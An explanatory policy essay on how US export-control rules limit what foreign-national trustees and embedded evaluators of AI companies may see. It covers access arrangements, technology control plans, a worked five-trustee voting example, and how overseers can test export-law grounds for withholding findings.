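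Outside evaluators have been promised the broadest access. In October, Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads Accenture's part of the work. These embedded evaluators are supposed to observe models during training and speak directly to staff.

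The June 26 letter exempted Anthropic's own foreign-national employees, but that exemption would not clearly have covered a foreign national employed by METR, even if she had employee-like access and worked at an Anthropic desk on an Anthropic laptop. Accenture raises a further question because its parent company is Irish and Faculty began in London. Sending a file to an office in either place would be an export.

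Companies and evaluators still have time to write export terms into these arrangements. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that in September there were no standards for what information embedded evaluators should receive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he wants legislation to include such evaluators. A law that gave them access without addressing export controls could give a foreign-national evaluator the right to enter the building but not to read the files.

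The UK AI Security Institute is the clearest example of an overseer outside the United States. It is part of a foreign government, so it is a foreign person regardless of the nationality of the people it sends. Anthropic did not submit its latest model to the institute in September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, but the two still work together.

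### What the bodies have published about export law

Anthropic's public descriptions of the Trust mention no export-control policy and no limit on what a foreign trustee may see. This is weak evidence that neither exists, since a company would normally keep such a policy in its internal compliance documents and would have little reason to announce that it had refused someone access. It is therefore unclear whether any of these bodies has lost access to material because of export controls.

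Anthropic cited commercial secrecy in one recent public refusal to share information. A committee of the UK House of Commons had asked about redactions in METR's report on AI research and development at the company. In a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK business, declined to provide the unredacted version. White said the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to verify.

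The letter does not mention export law, although Anthropic might have had to consider it before sending unpublished technology to London. The reason a company gives for withholding details matters to the overseer because the remedies differ. She can often meet a commercial objection by signing a stricter confidentiality agreement, but that agreement does not replace an export license if the company needs one.

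### Eight ways to divide access

| Arrangement | What it protects | What the overseer loses | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered reports | Technical detail, which only some members receive | The evidence behind the conclusions | Members with the full report worry about something the summary omits |
| Redaction | The controlled passages | Context around the gaps | The gaps cover scores, dates or criticism |
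| Supervised viewing | The file, against copying and forwarding | Time, notes and privacy | Sessions end before she finishes, or the supervisor works for the team under review |
| Access hosted in the US | Weights and code, which stay on the company's servers | Her own tools and downloads | Logs show downloads or logins from unexpected countries |
| Subcommittee of US persons | Details that other members would need a license to see | The chance to judge the evidence herself | The subcommittee reports conclusions without reasons |
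| US-person technical delegate | The model, which she never uses directly | Follow-up questions and first-hand experience | The delegate repeats management's figures, or forwards raw answers |
| License obtained in advance | The company and the overseer, against an unlawful disclosure | Flexibility, because the scope is fixed early | New material falls outside the license |
| Technology control plan | Everything in the file, against accidental release | Convenience and some privacy | Old accounts still work, or nobody knows who read what |

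Tiered reports and redaction cost the least and are usually tried first. METR used more than one tier of evidence in its work for Anthropic. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR reviewed part of a February 2026 risk report using a version that included five passages withheld from the public, along with a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In an earlier pilot, METR also interviewed key employees. In both reviews, it tried to mark the conclusions that depended on nonpublic evidence. A trust's subcommittee could do the same, so that foreign colleagues know which conclusions they cannot check.

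Companies should base the tiers on what the material contains. A stamp such as "board confidential" is meant to protect business secrets and doesn't show whether export controls apply. It may appear on a harmless budget and be missing from an email that contains a controlled protocol.

**Supervised viewing and US hosting** are better at preventing leaks than at solving licensing problems. If E reads a controlled transcript in a locked room, the company has released it to her, just as if she had taken a copy home. If D opens a document in Paris, its contents reach France even though the server is in California. Hosting is more useful for live access, because prompting a hosted model is probably not an export under the ordinary rules, but hosting would not have satisfied the June order.

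**A subcommittee of US persons** has a precedent among defense contractors. When a contractor with a security clearance comes under foreign ownership, the government can require its board to form a security committee of cleared US citizens to oversee its classified and export-controlled work. An AI company should not copy the citizenship requirement. B, who has a green card, can join the subcommittee while she is in California, and D can join whenever she is in the United States.

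Subcommittee members also need to know what they may tell the other overseers. They can report that the model gave useful help at a late stage of the work and that two graders disagreed with the company's rating. But if they explain which adjustment made a failed attempt succeed, they may release controlled technology themselves.

**A technical delegate** works best with a written test plan. Suppose C wants to check a new safety filter while an order bars her from the model. She writes 40 prompts, sets a pass mark and sends both to an American engineer in San Francisco. He runs the prompts and reports that the filter blocked 37, and he includes an expert's rating of the answers to the other three. His report is close to an ordinary test report. If C instead watched the answers arrive and chose each new prompt after seeing the last answer, she would in effect be using the model.

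The R Street Institute observed that nothing in the June directive prevented an American from querying the model and forwarding its answers to a foreign national. This made the order hard to enforce, but a compliance plan shouldn't rely on forwarding answers, because they can contain controlled technology. The trust should also hire and pay the delegate itself, because C gains little by sending him her own questions if he expects a promotion from the managers under review.

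**A license obtained in advance** is the only one of the eight that lets E read the full biology transcript. Its main weakness is the wait, which averaged 62 days in 2025. The application also gives the government a description of the company's tests and the person who wants to see them. Some overseers may dislike that, particularly if the government is also a customer of the company.

### What a technology control plan contains

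Universities write technology control plans when a laboratory works with controlled technology and some of its members are foreign nationals. Defense contractors with security clearances use these plans to keep foreign employees and visitors from seeing export-controlled information without authorization. A plan describes how an organization will comply with its license or, if it has none, prevent a release, but the plan itself does not authorize anything.

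A plan for E could have seven parts:

1. **Material.** List the controlled files and their ECCNs. Here these are the biology transcripts, the graders' notes and the answer key.
2. **People.** Name those who may open the files and the employees who may discuss them with her. Include assistants and interpreters.
3. **Place.** Say where she may read and what happens to printed copies. A glass-walled meeting room is a poor choice if the file is on the screen.
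4. **Computers.** Put the controlled files in a folder that her account cannot open until BIS grants the license, and keep a log.
5. **Training.** Explain the limits to her and to the staff who brief her, and have everyone sign.
6. **Checks.** Test the restrictions every few months by trying to open a forbidden file from an account with her permissions.
7. **Ending.** Close her access when the license expires, her status changes or she leaves the trust.

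The fourth part needs special care at an AI company because the software that handles board papers may use a model. Greenberg Traurig warns about tools that automatically adopt a developer's latest model. If the assistant in the board's document portal automatically switched to a restricted model, a foreign trustee could breach an order just by asking it to summarize the minutes.

When a company writes the access plan for its own trustees, it decides how closely they can examine it. Universities rarely have this problem, because the professor who writes a laboratory's plan usually wants her team to have as much access as the law allows. The company's plan should therefore require the trustees' approval. The trustees should also ask for a log of visits and refusals of access, so they can see whether refusals increase when test results are bad.

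The log also needs protection. If managers can see that E opened the same incident report four times, they can tell what she suspects before she raises it. The company's export-compliance officer can keep the log and show it to other managers only if there is a possible violation.

### One review, five members and four parts

Suppose the trust has to decide whether to object to the release of a new model. The company prepares a file with four parts:

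- **Summary.** It contains risk ratings, test scores and management's recommendation, but no technology.
- **Test transcripts.** They include working steps for producing one listed pathogen. The pathogen is under the usual license rule, which exempts members of the Australia Group.
- **Live access.** Each member can prompt the model, which stays on servers in California, about subjects that the company has already classified.
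- **Weights.** They are unpublished and EAR99.

A is an American in New York, B has a green card and is in California, C is a Canadian in Toronto, and D is a US and French citizen in Paris. E is in San Francisco on a visa and counts as Singaporean. None of them has ties to a restricted organization. The company has to make 20 decisions, one for each pairing of the five members with the four parts. "Yes" means the company needs no export license.

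**Under the law of December 2026, with no special order**

| Part | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test transcripts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | License first |
| Live access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the session excludes listed pathogens |
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only one of the 20 decisions requires a license, and one more comes with a condition. Sending the transcripts to C and D exports them to Canada and France, but this doesn't require a license because both countries belong to the Australia Group. Singapore does not, so sharing the transcripts with E requires a license. The condition is that E should not be able to generate the same material in a live session.

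The last row may surprise a security team, because the weights are probably the most damaging part of the file to lose. The company could reasonably refuse to copy them for anyone, but that is a security decision, and the company should apply it to A in New York as well as to E.

Now suppose that Commerce sends the company an order about this model, worded like the June 12 letter to Anthropic.

**Under an order like the June 12 letter**

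| Part | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test transcripts | Yes | Yes | Ask BIS | Ask BIS | License first |
| Live access | Yes | Yes | License first | License first | License first |
| Weights | Yes | Yes | License first | License first | License first |

Eleven decisions are still a "yes", seven now require a license and two are uncertain. C and E lose access to the model because they are foreign persons. D loses access because she is in Paris, and would regain it when she landed in San Francisco. The decisions on transcripts for C and D are uncertain because it is unclear whether the order covers saved answers.

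If E already held a license for pathogen technology, she could read the transcripts it described. She would still have to meet the order's separate requirement for live access to the model and for its weights.

### What the order does to a majority vote

Three of the five trustees can no longer use the model. The trust needs three votes to object to the release, and A and B have only two between them.

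Under the order, the trust can still vote, but every majority would include at least one trustee who could not use the model. Of the ten possible groups of three trustees, only three include both A and B, and one consists entirely of C, D and E.

The trust might respond by letting only A and B vote, but if its rules require three members for a quorum, it then cannot act. In that case, if the release goes ahead unless the trust objects, an order from Commerce has removed the company's main internal check. If the company needs the trust's consent, the same order blocks the release. Delegating the decision to A and B avoids the quorum problem, but they could split one to one.

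Flying D to San Francisco would do more than either change, because three members could then use the model, and A, B and D could form a majority in which everyone has tested it. B should put off any trip to London in the meantime, because using the model from there would be an export under the order.

The safest voting rule is probably to let all five members vote on a record they can all read. A and B, along with D if she travels, would examine the model and write down their findings without the controlled details. C and E could propose tests through a delegate. The trust should adopt this rule before any order arrives, because members who already disagree about a release will also disagree about who should vote on it.

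In June, Anthropic disabled two models it had already released, because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. For the same reason, a company that received such an order before releasing a model might have to postpone the release, which would give the trust more time. But the company could keep using the model internally with staff in the United States who are not foreign persons. The trustees should check whether internal use also needs their attention, especially if the model is doing research or has access to important systems.

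### When management cites export law to withhold a finding

Export law would give a company a convenient excuse to hide a bad result. Management usually classifies the material, and a foreign-national overseer cannot check the classification because management says she may not read the file. If the company cites an is-informed letter, she cannot look that up either. An overseer who accepts the refusal may never learn that the missing appendix contained only a poor test score.

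A company's refusal to share a document on export-control grounds deserves suspicion if it covers the whole document rather than particular passages, because scores, dates and criticism of management rarely count as "technology" under export rules. It also deserves suspicion if the company has already sent the same file to a foreign contractor whose nationality would trigger the same license requirement.

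The best way to test the company's explanation in the invented trust is to ask for A's copy of the transcripts. A is an American in New York, so the deemed-export rule cannot explain withholding them from her. If the company refuses her too, it must have another reason. That reason may be good, such as the security of the pathogen data, or nuclear weapons information that even a citizen may not read. But the company should state it rather than cite E's status for a restriction that applies to everyone.

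When a company withholds something on export grounds, the overseer should ask for four things in writing:

1. **The classification.** She needs the ECCN for each part of the file, or confirmation that it is EAR99, and the name of the person who decided. "Export-controlled" is not a classification.
2. **The provision relied on.** This should identify the rule that requires a license, the country it applies to and the reason for control. If the source is a letter to the company, she should ask for its date and for the words that cover this material.
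3. **Written advice.** A lawyer should set out the conclusion and the facts behind it. The company may worry that sharing the full advice would waive legal privilege, in which case a short signed statement may have to do.
4. **A version that she can read.** The company should provide a summary or redacted copy by a definite date, early enough for her to use it before the vote.

A and B can then compare that version with the original. They should tell E whether it leaves out any finding that could change her vote, which they can do without describing the controlled steps. If they cannot agree on whether the summary is fair, that is also important for E to know.

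Embedded evaluators need a similar safeguard. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes. A public note giving the reason for each redaction would help readers tell legal restrictions from commercial ones.

### The case for caution

Management has good reasons to be careful, and when it cites export controls in refusing to share a file, that is often its real reason. The government can fine a company for an honest mistake about a single appendix, and the trustee who reads the appendix may also be liable. A general counsel who holds back a file for two days while a biologist checks it is protecting both the trustee and the company.

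A disclosure is also hard to reverse, because the company can send a withheld page later but cannot make someone forget a protocol. This argument for withholding is weaker when a vote on a release is imminent, since a trustee cannot take back an uninformed vote either. The risk of an uninformed vote is a reason to start classification early, but it does not justify skipping classification.

Trustees can be harder to protect than staff because they may use personal devices, travel often and rely on assistants who work for someone else, and the company has few ways to discipline them. Some of the information they receive would be sensitive even without export law. Anthropic, for example, keeps some safety information from the public because it could help malicious actors or reveal the company's computing and training methods. American trustees can leak this information too, so these concerns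 justify similar precautions for every trustee.

Management also has to follow rules that the government can change within hours. On June 12, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with an order that left several questions about overseers unanswered. A lawyer in that position would be right to stop all foreign access first and sort out the details afterwards. Overseers should judge the company by whether, over the following week, it asks BIS about the unclear cases, applies for licenses and restores access to everything the order did not cover.

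Both sides can agree on a timetable in advance. In the invented trust, all five members could receive the summary on the first day, and A and B could also receive the transcripts that day. Management would have two working days to tell E in writing why it was withholding them, and three more to produce a redacted copy. If she still disputed the classification, an outside export lawyer chosen jointly by the trust and the company would read the unredacted transcripts and decide whether the company could release more without a license.

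BIS is unlikely to classify the transcripts before the vote, so the lawyer's answer may be the best available. If the lawyer sides with management, the company should apply for E's license, and the trust should consider postponing the vote. If the trust votes anyway, the minutes should record what E was not allowed to read and under which provision.
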